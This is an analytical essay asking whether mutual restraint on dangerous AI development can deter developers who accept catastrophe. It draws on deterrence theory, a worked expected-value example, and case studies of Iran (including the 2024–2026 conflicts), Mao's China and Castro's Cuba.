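# Does Coordination on AI Risk Assume Every Developer Is a Rational, Deterrable Actor?

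## Deterrence, rationality and what it means to accept a catastrophe

Many proposals for limiting the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence rely on mutual restraint, in which each party holds back from dangerous AI development on the understanding that the others do too. The parties may be the companies that build the most capable systems or the governments with power over those companies. The people who draft these proposals most want to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They usually expect such a catastrophe, if it happens, to come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

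Much of the reasoning about deterrence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and, on the usual account, each held back because it feared what would follow. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, contrasts that standoff, in which all sides dreaded the worst outcome, with an AI race in which some developers would accept it. If such developers exist, whether mutual restraint can still hold them depends on what restrains them. Developers who don't fear the catastrophe may still be deterred by other consequences, and those whom no consequence deters may still lack the means to go ahead.

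### Three sources of restraint

Under shared fear, each party holds back because it wants to avoid the catastrophe, so nobody has to make threats. This works only if each party dreads the outcome, believes the project could cause it, and thinks holding back would leave things better than going ahead. A developer can meet the first two conditions but not the third if a less careful rival seems certain to go ahead anyway.

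Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they gain. They have to fear that loss, but not necessarily the catastrophe itself. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling explains that whoever makes the threat has to know what the other side values and fears. The other side has to understand which behaviour will bring on the harm. It also has to believe that giving way will avert the harm because, as Schelling notes, certain death leaves a person no choice.

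The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, include that assurance in their definition of a deterrence strategy, which joins a threat to an offer of some tolerable state of affairs if the adversary refrains. They argue that analysts go wrong when they forget the offer, and they give an example from the Cold War. Extra nuclear weapons can weaken deterrence against a first strike, even though they add to the threat, if they also give their owner a reason to strike first. The promise to leave a peaceful rival alone then becomes hard to believe, and the rival may decide to strike before it is too late.

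Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the actor in return, even if the act succeeds, while deterrence by denial convinces the actor that the attempt will fail. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses seven conditions for successful deterrence to judge whether threats of sabotage could restrain AI projects. It gives economic sanctions in response to an invasion as an example of punishment, and arming the threatened country so that the invasion fails as an example of denial. In terms of expected value, Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, punishment raises the costs of defiance and denial lowers its benefits. In both cases, the adversary discounts the threat by the chance that the deterrer will not carry it out.

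Trager and Zagorcheva set out further requirements for punishment. The deterrer must be able to harm something the adversary values more than its expected gain from acting. The deterrer must also have a reason to follow through. If carrying out the threat would leave the deterrer worse off than doing nothing, the adversary has reason to call the bluff.

Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial both work by influencing what an actor decides, while denial of means takes away the materials, money, people or chips the actor needs, whatever the actor believes or wants. Schelling calls this brute force and notes that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, whereas a threat of pain works only on a victim with something to lose. For example, a driver who bullies his way through a junction relies on the other driver valuing his car or his limbs, so the tactic fails against a vehicle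 with nobody in it.

The same measure can deter people or physically prevent them from acting. Schelling's example is jail, where a large number of prisoners is a sign of success if the aim is to keep criminals off the streets, but of failure if the aim is to frighten people out of crime. Similarly, controls on the sale of advanced chips may discourage a developer who concludes that the project cannot succeed, which is deterrence by denial, and may leave an undiscouraged developer without enough chips to finish, which is denial of means. Only denial of means works on a developer who is beyond persuasion. But brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation from its target, so seizing a developer's chips does not get a government honest reports about what the developer has already built.

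### What deterrence theorists mean by "rational"

*Deterrence theory*, a review of the field by Quackenbush (2010), distinguishes procedural from instrumental rationality. People often confuse the two when they object that deterrence assumes rational opponents and that fanatics are not rational. A procedurally rational actor gathers the available information, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and picks the best. Many leaders fall short of that, especially in a crisis. Instrumental rationality requires only that an actor facing two options take the one whose outcome they prefer, whatever that preference is and however they came by it. Anger or faith may shape what a person wants without making the person irrational in this sense.

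A fanatic with firm aims counts as rational on that definition, perhaps more so than a wavering moderate. Trager and Zagorcheva claim that, in practice, terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies that advance them, even if not every member does.

The thin definition has its own drawback. Quackenbush concedes that nobody can easily prove that a person chose against their own preferences, and says this is why theorists simply assume rationality. But if every action is rational by assumption, knowing that an opponent is rational doesn't help the deterrer predict whether a threat will work. The requirement in MIRI's essay, that a person be responsive to costs and benefits at least in the sense of taking them into account, is more useful in practice. It is still undemanding and implies neither good aims nor good judgement, but a real person could fail to meet it.

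Payne (2026), in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, disputes the common belief that a rational opponent can always be deterred. Leaders differ over which goals are reasonable, and for a threat to work, they must be able to back away from their goal, however reluctantly. Honour, ideology or religion can make them unable to do so. Payne's examples range from the islanders of Melos, who defied Athens in 416 BC, to Japan's war minister in 1945. A better threat does not help in such cases, and Payne concludes that physical control of the opponent may be the only thing that works. Payne also argues for a larger and more varied American nuclear arsenal, but a reader can accept the explanation of why deterrence fails without accepting that recommendation.

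An older assumption in the nuclear literature matters more for AI than rationality does. What Quackenbush calls classical deterrence theory assumes that nuclear war is so destructive that everyone ranks it last. Even in the nuclear case, this assumption undermines the threat that is supposed to keep the peace. Suppose a Challenger decides whether to attack, and a Defender then decides whether to fight or give in. If both rank fighting last, the Defender will give in once attacked, and the Challenger, foreseeing this, will attack. The theorists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour drop the assumption. In their version, preferences vary, and a Defender's threat is credible only if the Defender actually prefers fighting to conceding.

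Their repair concerns the Defender's preferences, but the Challenger's can vary too. A developer who ranks human extinction above losing a race, or above never building superintelligence, has unusual preferences but may be acting on them consistently. Whether everyone ranks the catastrophe last depends on what they want, and no assumption about rationality settles that.

### Four reasons for going ahead

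A catastrophe-accepting developer is one who would go ahead despite a serious chance of catastrophe. Four quite different states of mind can lead there.

The developer may not be weighing costs at all, in which case threats won't deter them. They may feel bound by destiny or divine command, or be so caught up in a project that they never ask what it might do. Such people probably rarely lead large organisations, because running one takes a good deal of calculation. Where they exist, the only way left to restrain them is to deny them the means to proceed.

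A developer may also weigh the consequences of its actions but not see the catastrophe as a bad one, because it is indifferent to it or even welcomes it. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982–83) gives milder examples of intended punishments that turned out to be rewards. In the early 1900s, Theodore Roosevelt warned Cuba's warring factions that he would send in troops if they raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so both began raiding. In another case, a British general punished a slack major by excluding him from the remaining field exercises, which delighted the major because he had been counting the days until he could go shooting in Scotland. Likewise, a warning that a project might end humanity would not deter a developer who would be content with that outcome.

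Another developer fears the catastrophe but goes ahead because losing the race looks worse. The rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or might build it more carelessly and cause the same catastrophe. Schaub points out that restraint has its own downsides, abroad and at home, and that theorists have thought much less about the consequences of restraint than about the downsides of action. Jervis's account of Vietnam shows how badly a deterrer can misjudge the way an opponent weighs its options. American officials in the 1960s worked hard to make their threat of a long and punishing war believable, but North Vietnam may well have believed it and preferred that war to giving up reunification.

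The last possibility is that the developer does not believe the catastrophe will happen. Jervis writes that Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but that many expected a limited war and then a settlement. They cared about avoiding ruin but did not foresee it. Similarly, a developer who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may care about human survival as much as anyone, and is "accepting" a catastrophe only by other people's estimates.

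The four cases can look alike from outside, because the developer goes ahead in each, but the remedies differ. Better evidence about the danger might stop the disbeliever, and proof that the rival has stopped might stop the anxious racer, but neither gives the indifferent developer a reason to stop.

### Whose preferences count

"Developer" can mean a person, a company or a state, and a threat that works on one may have no effect on another. Schelling illustrates this with the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs terrified Londoners, and Churchill worried that people might panic, but to his government the bombs were a cause of lateness and lost work. Fear of a few casualties was not going to change the government's decisions, however it affected individuals on their way to the office.

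A founder might accept human extinction while the company's investors, directors and engineers do not, and a threat to their money or liberty could stop the company without changing the founder's views. But persuading one person may achieve little. Trager and Zagorcheva observe that deterring particular individuals weakens a terrorist group only if the group has few people who could replace them, so deterring a chief scientist must do little to a laboratory that can hire another. Leaders also consider how their own supporters will react. In what Schaub calls the Internal Logic Model, a government or group acts abroad mainly to hold itself together at home, so a foreign threat may matter less to it than the risk of looking weak.

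Deterrence between states is further complicated because private firms do most AI development. MIRI notes that a government may let its companies keep working towards superintelligence because it fears that any interference would spoil the country's chance of winning. A state that fears the catastrophe would then be protecting a company that may not fear it. Another state can threaten the government, but the threat restrains the company only if the government is able and willing to pass it on.

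### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. It follows the form that Schaub describes, in which an adversary compares the expected value of defiance with that of compliance. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A developer's payoff from proceeding is

(1 − q)(wV − cD) − qL

and the developer compares it with R, the value of holding back. V is the value of success and w its chance. D is the harm of a catastrophe, as the developer judges it, and c its chance. The chance that someone stops the project is q, and L is what the developer loses in that case.

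Take V = 100, w = 0.7, c = 0.2 and R = 0, and suppose at first that nobody is trying to stop the project (q = 0). A developer who regards the catastrophe as ten times as bad as success is good (D = 1,000) expects 70 − 200 = −130 from going ahead, so shared fear of the catastrophe is enough to stop them. A developer who is indifferent to the catastrophe (D = 0) expects 70, and one who mildly welcomes it (D = −50) expects 80, so both proceed.

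The disbeliever has the same D of 1,000 as the developer who stopped, but believes that c is 0.001 and so expects a payoff of 69. The belief need not be that extreme. With these values, the payoff is positive whenever the believed chance of catastrophe is below 7 per cent, so a developer could believe the project has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, mind a great deal, and still find it worthwhile. For the racer, proceeding is still worth −130, but R changes. If losing the race is worth −200, proceeding is the better choice.

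Now suppose someone threatens to stop the project, with an even chance of succeeding (q = 0.5) and a loss of 100 to the developer (L = 100).

| Developer | Proceeding, no threat | Proceeding under threat | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads the catastrophe | −130 | −115 | 0 |
| Is indifferent to it | 70 | −15 | 0 |
| Welcomes it | 80 | −10 | 0 |
| Does not believe in it | 69 | −15.5 | 0 |
| Dreads it, but dreads losing more | −130 | −115 | −200 |

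The threat deters the indifferent developer and even the one who welcomes the catastrophe, because both care about the 100 they stand to lose, though neither has come to care about human survival. The table leaves out anyone who doesn't weigh costs at all, since the formula doesn't apply to them.

The racer is harder to deter than the developer who would be glad to see humanity go. With L at 100 the threat fails, because the payoff from proceeding is −115, which is still better than −200 for holding back. L would have to exceed 270 to make holding back the better option. That may overstate the difficulty, because a racer whose project someone has stopped has presumably lost the race as well. If that adds a further 200 to the loss, the payoff from proceeding falls to −215 and the threat just works. Raising R is a gentler way to get the same result. If the racer can see that the rival has stopped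 too, holding back no longer means losing, so R rises back above −130 and shared fear is again enough to make the racer hold back.

The loss L matters as much as the chance of failure. If L is 0 for the indifferent developer and q stays at 0.5, the payoff is 35, so the threat fails. A developer who loses nothing by failing will try however small the chance of success. Failed projects usually involve some loss. With L = 10, denial begins to deter this developer once the chance of being stopped passes 87.5 per cent; with L = 100, the threshold is about 41 per cent. A deterrer who can only delay or damage a project, and cannot impose a large loss for failure, therefore needs a high chance of stopping it.

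The probabilities in the formula are the developer's own beliefs, so a threat that the developer has not noticed, or thinks is a bluff, leaves q at zero. The formula also simplifies by valuing a gamble at its average outcome. MIRI points out that a cautious leadership might turn down a project with a favourable average outcome if the chance of a large loss were high enough, which would make deterrence somewhat easier than the table indicates. Deterrence would be harder if the leadership liked taking risks.

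Deterrence requires a threat to something the actor values, which need not be human survival and can be difficult to identify. Jervis says that one could not have coerced Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, by threatening to destroy his cities. American planners under Harold Brown, the defence secretary at the end of the 1970s, reasoned that Soviet leaders valued the army, the security forces and the Communist Party as well as the lives of their people, and planned to threaten those institutions. Jervis thought the principle was sound but doubted that anyone had thought it through, since leaders who believed their own doctrine might expect the party to re-form after a war.

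Trager and Zagorcheva recommend deterring terrorists who do not fear death by threatening their political goals instead of their lives. A developer who accepts extinction may similarly have a fortune, a company, or an ambition to be the one who builds the AI, all of which a court or government could threaten. The method fails only when the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, so that there is no outcome both would prefer to doing their worst to each other. If a developer wanted only the catastrophe, there would be no bargain to offer, and the remaining option would be to deny them the means to cause it.

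## Iran: the dispute over whether a state can be beyond deterrence

For two decades, strategists suspected the Islamic Republic of Iran of being undeterrable more often than any other government. Its clerical rulers enriched uranium, called for the end of Israel and honoured martyrs. Some analysts held that a nuclear-armed Iran could be deterred much as other nuclear states are. Others feared that the prospect of retaliation, which had restrained the Soviet Union, would not stop Iran's rulers from starting a nuclear war, and might even appeal to them.

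### Waltz's case for the bomb

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz supplied the optimists' theory in a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to put survival before its other aims. A government that wants territory or the triumph of its faith will get neither if it ceases to exist. Leaders can still gamble on a conventional war, because they may win and will probably survive if they lose. But if the victim has nuclear weapons, the attacker cannot count on destroying every warhead in a first strike, so retaliation is close to certain, and the harm from a few surviving warheads could outweigh the gains of any conquest. Waltz thought even a rash leader could see this, so he expected nuclear weapons to make their owners cautious and welcomed their gradual spread.

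Suppose a leader thinks that losing the country would be a thousand times as bad as a successful attack would be good. Any chance of retaliation above about one in a thousand then makes the attack a bad bet. The leader could underestimate the chance of near-certain retaliation a hundredfold and still hold back, which is why Waltz worried so little about poor judgement. But this margin for error depends entirely on how much the leader dreads losing the country, and no chance of retaliation would deter a leader who does not dread it.

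The arms-control specialist Michael Krepon collected Waltz's bolder claims in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009). Waltz claimed that nuclear weapons make weak states especially careful, and that the governments with the shakiest political control are the least likely to start a weapons programme. He also criticised advocates of missile defence for imagining enemies who were clever enough to work out the effects of future defences but couldn't see that launching an attack would lead to their own destruction.

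In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012), Waltz applied the theory to Iran, the hardest case. He argued that Israel's nuclear monopoly was the real source of instability in the Middle East and that an Iranian bomb would restore a balance. He thought Iran's rulers talked wildly but wanted to survive like any other leaders. When the European Union announced an embargo on Iranian oil, for instance, they threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz and then left it open. Waltz also thought it would be less stable for Iran to stop just short of building a bomb. Israel would fear that capability less than an actual bomb and would continue its sabotage and assassinations until Iran concluded that it needed an actual bomb.

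### Sagan's answer: leaders do not hold the weapons

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz through three editions of a shared book, argued that deterrence could fail even if no leader was mad, because the organisations that look after nuclear weapons follow routines and pursue interests of their own. Military officers are more inclined than civilians to think war inevitable, and so to favour striking while they have the advantage. Where civilian control is weak, they may get their way. Armed services may also neglect the dull and expensive work of making an arsenal survive a surprise attack, and the near-certain retaliation in Waltz's argument depends on that work.

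Accidents are also a risk. Sagan's history of American near-misses describes one from October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a sentry at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sentry raised the alarm, but a wrongly wired system at an airfield in Wisconsin signaled war instead of an intruder. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

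Krepon called the debate a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a little too harsh on Waltz, because an accident could destroy a city and he could still be right that nuclear weapons make wars rarer. But Krepon's standard seems fair for deciding whether governments should let nuclear weapons spread, since one failure might do more harm than all the avoided wars would have done.

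Sagan objects that a nuclear-armed state can be dangerous even if its leaders can be deterred. A government whose members all dread nuclear war might still start one because of a false alarm, or lose a warhead to disloyal guards. Threatening retaliation does little to prevent either, because neither begins with a decision that the threat could change.

### The claim that Iran is different

The historian Bernard Lewis attacked Waltz's first premise, without naming Waltz, in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2006. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, often spoke of the Hidden Imam, the twelfth leader of the Shia community, who most Shia Muslims believe vanished in the ninth century and will return before the end of the world. For people who expect that end soon, Lewis wrote, mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement". Lewis also noted that Ahmadinejad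 had promised an answer about the nuclear programme by 22 August, which fell that year on the anniversary of Muhammad's night journey to heaven. He advised readers to bear in mind that something cataclysmic might happen then, but did not predict that it would, and the date passed without such an event.

If Lewis was right, what Waltz counted as a loss is a gain, and a bigger threat only makes the attack more attractive. The Israeli analyst Shmuel Bar came close to this position in *Can Cold War Deterrence Apply to a Nuclear Iran?* (2011), which describes a belief that the faithful can hasten the Imam's return by confronting his enemies. Bar writes that key members of the Revolutionary Guards, the ideological branch of Iran's armed forces, "purportedly" held this belief.

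Bar's better argument is that a president who has told his followers that heaven protects them will find it hard to retreat in a crisis, even if he privately doubts this. This is the leader Payne describes, who cannot back down. Bar adds that each faction in Tehran might be rational while the government as a whole is not, because factions had started quarrels with neighbouring countries to outdo one another.

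The military historian Frederick Kagan made a more careful case in *Deterrence Misapplied* (2010). He granted that the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, seemed to prize the regime's survival and to run a cautiously aggressive foreign policy, much as Soviet leaders had. But Kagan saw a danger in the succession. The supreme leader would probably have sole authority to order a nuclear launch, Iran had no deputy supreme leader, and nobody could say who would control the weapons between one leader's death and the selection of the next. Ahmadinejad's rise had shown that a man with an apocalyptic outlook could reach the presidency.

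Kagan used European examples to show that such people sometimes win. In 1923 the German officer Joachim von Stülpnagel wanted his country to prepare for a war that would end either in victory or in destruction together with the enemy, and Hitler later acted on much the same idea. Some senior Soviet figures thought fifty or a hundred million deaths would be acceptable if they ended capitalism, but they had to persuade the Politburo, a cautious committee, and never did. Kagan worried that Iran had no such committee and might not develop one.

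In a June 2012 National Review article, Payne and Robert Joseph, a former American under secretary of state for arms control, criticized treating "rational" and "deterrable" as synonyms. Their main example is Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. President Anwar Sadat went to war against a state that many believed had nuclear weapons, because he thought Egypt's honour required it and hoped to make the superpowers step in. Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, said later that nobody had thought Sadat so irrational. Joseph and Payne reply that Sadat was perfectly rational and that deterrence still failed.

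They claimed only that nobody could be confident Iran's leaders would avoid such risks. They were more confident that a nuclear Iran would sponsor more terrorism and bully its neighbours more freely. In *Iran and the Threat of Nuclear Weapons*, the Israeli historian Yoav Tenembaum uses Waltz's own theory to make a similar argument. He points out that the theory implies Israel would never use nuclear weapons over attacks by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran armed. A nuclear Iran, safer from attack itself, would then have less reason to hold Hezbollah back.

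Lewis's argument depends on Iran having leaders who would welcome destruction. Bar and Kagan also take that possibility seriously, and Kagan thought some of Ahmadinejad's statements suggested that he might find a nuclear exchange with Israel appealing. But Kagan's doubts about custody and succession do not depend on it and are closer to Sagan's, and Tenembaum predicts a bolder Iran that calculates very well. Evidence that Iranian leaders wanted to live would greatly weaken Lewis's argument but barely affect those doubts or Tenembaum's prediction.

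### How Iran responded to costs before 2023

Critics called Lewis's view the "martyr state" view. Andrew Grotto, a security analyst, found in *Is Iran a "Martyr State"?* (2009) that its supporters had offered very little evidence for such a radical claim. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* adds that the apocalyptic talk came from the president, who had comparatively little power. It also argues that a country as badly outgunned as Iran would want deterrence to work, and that too many officials would have to agree to a suicidal attack.

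The president's weakness is a good answer to anyone who relies on Ahmadinejad's speeches. The argument from the number of officials is weaker if Kagan is right that one man could send the order straight to the commander of the nuclear forces. The American Conservative also relies on a fatwa, or religious ruling, by Khamenei forbidding nuclear weapons, but Bar doubted that it existed. Even if it did, a ruler can revise it, and in 2024 Iranian officials said publicly that they might have to.

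The actions of Iran's leaders are better evidence than their statements. The longest test was the war with Iraq, which began in 1980, and both camps cite it. Bar stresses its length, as Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, insisted that removing Saddam Hussein was a religious duty and kept fighting despite enormous loss of life. Joseph and Payne stress its end in 1988, when Khomeini accepted a ceasefire that had essentially been available since 1982, because the war had begun to threaten his regime. He compared the decision to drinking a cup of poison.

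The two readings are compatible. Six years of soldiers' deaths did not persuade Khomeini to change course, but a danger to the Islamic Republic did. An enemy that threatened only to kill more Iranians might have wrongly concluded that he could not be deterred, because it was threatening something he valued less than the republic's survival. American planners had likewise reasoned that deterring the Soviet Communist Party required threatening what its leaders valued most.

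Khomeini's theology also gave its adherents a religious reason to avoid national suicide. As Joseph and Payne note, he taught that preserving the Islamic Republic was the supreme religious value, and that almost any act was permissible for its sake. The doctrine is less reassuring about a regime close to collapse, which might regard a nuclear strike as one of the permissible acts.

Iran changed course again in 2003. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Brewer says that Tehran then halted its secret weapons programme because of international pressure and the risk of attack. Iran's aims did not change, however, and it kept improving its ability to enrich uranium.

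### A very small chance of a suicidal state

A defender of Lewis can accept this record and still argue for prevention. Even if the chance that Iran's rulers would embrace nuclear war is tiny, the harm would be so great that it calls for extreme measures. In *Israel and Iran at the eleventh hour*, the political scientist Louis René Beres and John Chain, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear bombers, write that the probability of facing such an enemy would be very low, while the expected harm of a single failure of deterrence could be very high.

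They draw a milder conclusion than their premises might suggest. They call a leadership "irrational" if it values something more than national survival, and they think a threat to what it values could still deter it. They still considered a pre-emptive attack an option, but they thought the opportunity had nearly gone, and most of their advice was about living with an Iranian bomb.

Part of Beres and Chain's advice weakens the case for alarm. They suggest that Israel might pretend to be irrational, and they quote the Israeli general Moshe Dayan, who wanted enemies to see the country as "a mad dog". If a sane government can gain by seeming not to fear destruction, Iranian talk of martyrdom is poor evidence of what Iranians believed. Beres and Chain accept this, and say that Israel must first establish whether the enemy is only pretending.

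The case for preventive war needs more than a small probability and a large harm. Let p be the chance that a nuclear-armed Iran would one day start a nuclear war whatever the retaliation, H the deaths that would follow, r the share of that chance that a preventive war would remove, and C the deaths the preventive war would cause. Counting only deaths, prevention is worth it when

p × r × H > C

Suppose H is 5 million, C is 10,000 (roughly the scale of the 2026 war), and the war would halve the risk, so r = 0.5. Prevention then saves more lives than it takes if p is above 0.4 per cent. At 1 per cent it would save 25,000 lives on average, and at 0.1 per cent only 2,500. So the argument is not absurd, but "very low" could mean either figure, and nobody can measure p to within a factor of ten.

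The same formula applies to every nuclear state. No government can prove that all its future leaders will fear death, and Kagan's own examples come from Germany and the Soviet Union. If a chance that nobody can rule out were enough to justify an attack, it would have justified attacking China before its first test in 1964, when American officials were just as alarmed about Mao. Anyone who singles out Iran has to show that p is unusually high there, which requires the kind of evidence that the appeal to small probabilities was supposed to make unnecessary.

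A more serious difficulty is that r could be negative. An attack might destroy the centrifuges but also convince the survivors that only a bomb will keep them safe. If the second effect is larger, the attack raises the chance of the catastrophe, and a larger H is then a stronger reason not to attack. The severity of a nuclear war is not evidence of whether bombing would make one more or less likely.

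### Three years on the threshold

Events since 2023 bear on r as well as on Iran's sensitivity to consequences. By October of that year, when Hamas attacked Israel and war began in Gaza, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, but American intelligence saw no evidence of a decision to build one. Strategists call this hedging. A state that hedges hopes that the ability to build a bomb quickly will deter enemies almost as well as a bomb would. Brewer, a former American intelligence official, studied whether it did. The study relies on public sources and conversations with officials, so its account of Tehran's thinking is inference.

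Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early February 2024. The early American responses were mild, and Brewer thinks Iranian officials took them as a sign of success. In January, Iran's nuclear chief said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without a bomb. Later that month, an attack killed three American service members. The United States struck 85 targets on 2 February. Iran made the militias in Iraq and Syria stop, and the attacks ended two days after the strikes.

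In April 2024, after Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria, Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the general responsible for guarding its nuclear sites warned that an Israeli threat to those sites could lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Observers understood this to mean building a bomb. Israel responded with a small strike that destroyed air-defence equipment protecting a nuclear site.

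By the autumn Iran was in much greater danger. Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. On 1 October Iran launched some 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, mostly, its officials said, to save face with its allies. Israel struck back on 26 October, wrecking Iran's best air defences and equipment for making missile fuel. Iran's threats to build a bomb then almost stopped, though a government bent on martyrdom, or one confident in its nuclear threats, might have been expected to threaten more loudly. Its nuclear chief said that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would require an act of parliament and ninety days' notice, and officials played down the damage from the Israeli strikes, which made it easier not to retaliate.

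Brewer concludes that Iran's leaders had come to see their threats as more likely to provoke an attack than to prevent one. Other causes may have contributed, including the election of a more moderate president that summer, but the timing is hard to explain if the leaders were indifferent to the consequences of their actions.

The same danger also pushed Iran towards a weapon. During 2024, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists working on computer models, explosives and metals useful for a bomb. By early 2025 they were reportedly looking at a cruder design they could finish sooner. This work helped persuade Israel to attack in June 2025. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and senior commanders, and the United States then bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan.

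Iran met all three of the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's conditions for deterrence without a bomb: it could make the material, it had a great deal at stake, and its programme was not unambiguously military. The deterrent still failed. Brewer argues that the programme was advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack, while Iran's conventional forces were too weak to punish an attack. Israel also appears to have doubted, correctly, that Iran would carry out its threat. In 2024, American opposition probably did more than fear of an Iranian bomb to hold Israel back, but that opposition disappeared under President Trump.

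Tristan Volpe, another political scientist whom Brewer discusses, argues that a state very close to a bomb can easily convince others that it will build one, but struggles to convince them that it won't. Iran's threat therefore also lacked the believable promise that Trager and Zagorcheva require.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger campaign, which Brewer says was meant to topple the government. An Israeli air strike killed Khamenei on the first day. An interim council took over, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The succession crisis Kagan had described came during a war, but Iran had no nuclear arsenal for the factions to fight over.

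Iran had calibrated its earlier attacks and had given notice of the one in April 2024. In 2026 it struck American bases and energy facilities around the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a step Waltz had praised it for not taking. Brewer argues that Iran's earlier restraint depended on a belief that its enemies' aims were limited. Once Iran's leaders expected destruction whatever they did, they were in the position of Schelling's person facing certain death. Iran's behavior changed because it could hope to save less by holding back, though observers who saw only the spring of 2026 might have concluded that it was undeterrable.

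Iran took an alternative to destruction when one reappeared. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in June on a framework to end a war that had killed thousands, and left the nuclear programme to later talks. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported that tankers were moving through the strait again and that the United States lifted its blockade on 18 June. But fighting resumed on 8 July, and CBS News' *U.S.-Iran Latest* described mediators trying to keep the talks going after an "intense flare-up".

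The bombing has had mixed results in denying Iran the means to build a bomb, an effort that some advocates of an AI ban treat as a precedent. It destroyed much of the enrichment programme but not the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, much of which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, put that stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the estimate dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency can no longer establish how much uranium there is or where it is. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief has ruled out sending it abroad under any deal with Washington.

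Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025, and in November 2026 Western governments were still pressing Iran to admit them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. That month the IAEA also told governments that it was concerned about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. Counting what is left requires Iran's cooperation, which bombing cannot secure. The sign of r in the preventive-war sum is therefore still unknown. Iran has fewer machines than in 2025, but its enemies know less about its uranium and its new leaders have more reason to want a bomb.

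### Why a state without the bomb cannot settle the argument

From 1988 to 2026, Iran's leaders repeatedly backed down when their regime was in danger and persisted when they thought it was safe to do so. This is strong evidence against the view that Iran is a martyr state. It is also evidence against assuming that deterrence will work reliably, because the leaders responded to risks as they perceived them and often misjudged them. They misread American patience in 2023, overrated their own threats in 2024, and responded to growing danger with secret weapons research.

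None of this directly tests Waltz's theory that possessing nuclear weapons makes a state cautious and makes others cautious towards it, because Iran never possessed any. Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran, which is roughly what Waltz expected. In 1997, as Brewer notes, he called virtual arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent", and in 2012 he predicted that Israel would keep attacking one. Supporters of his theory can only speculate that a real bomb would have prevented the wars of 2025 and 2026, and opponents can only speculate that Israel would have struck earlier, as soon as it saw Iran assembling one.

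Iran attacked Israel twice in 2024 alone, although almost everyone believes Israel has nuclear weapons. Egypt under Sadat had also attacked Israel half a century earlier. But nobody expected Israel to answer a limited missile attack with a nuclear one, so the Iranian leaders who ordered the attacks were not accepting national destruction. To learn whether fear of nuclear retaliation would restrain them, we would have to see how they acted when they had the bomb and a strong reason to use it. Even then, if they never used it, it would be hard to tell whether they had been deterred or had never wanted to.

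## China in 1957–1964 and Cuba in 1962: leaders who said they could accept nuclear war

Mao Zedong's China comes closest to the test that Iran never provided. In 1957, Mao told fellow Communists that the world could lose half its people in a nuclear war and recover. He had nuclear weapons from 1964 until his death in 1976. Fidel Castro never had any, but in October 1962 he urged the Soviet Union to use its nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba, and he later said he had known that Cuba would not survive.

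### What Mao said in Moscow

In November 1957, Mao told a conference of more than sixty Communist and workers' parties that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said this guess was probably too low. According to the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he called the prospect very scary but added that losing half the population "would not be that bad". He said the other half would live, imperialism would be gone, and the population would grow back within a century. The English version is a translation of a Russian record of a speech in Chinese, so it may not convey his exact tone.

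The rest of the speech fits badly with the passage's suggestion that the prospect of mass death could not deter Mao. He was talking about a war that the West had forced on the Communist countries, and he gave this as his reason for tolerating the losses. He also said that those countries needed fifteen years of peace and should use all means to get them. By the end of that period, he expected the Soviet Union to have overtaken the United States, and China to have overtaken Britain. A leader who thinks he is winning has good reason to wait, even if he cares little about the dead, so R, the value of holding back in the earlier worked example, was high. Mao could have meant what he said about half of humanity dying and still not have wanted to start a war.

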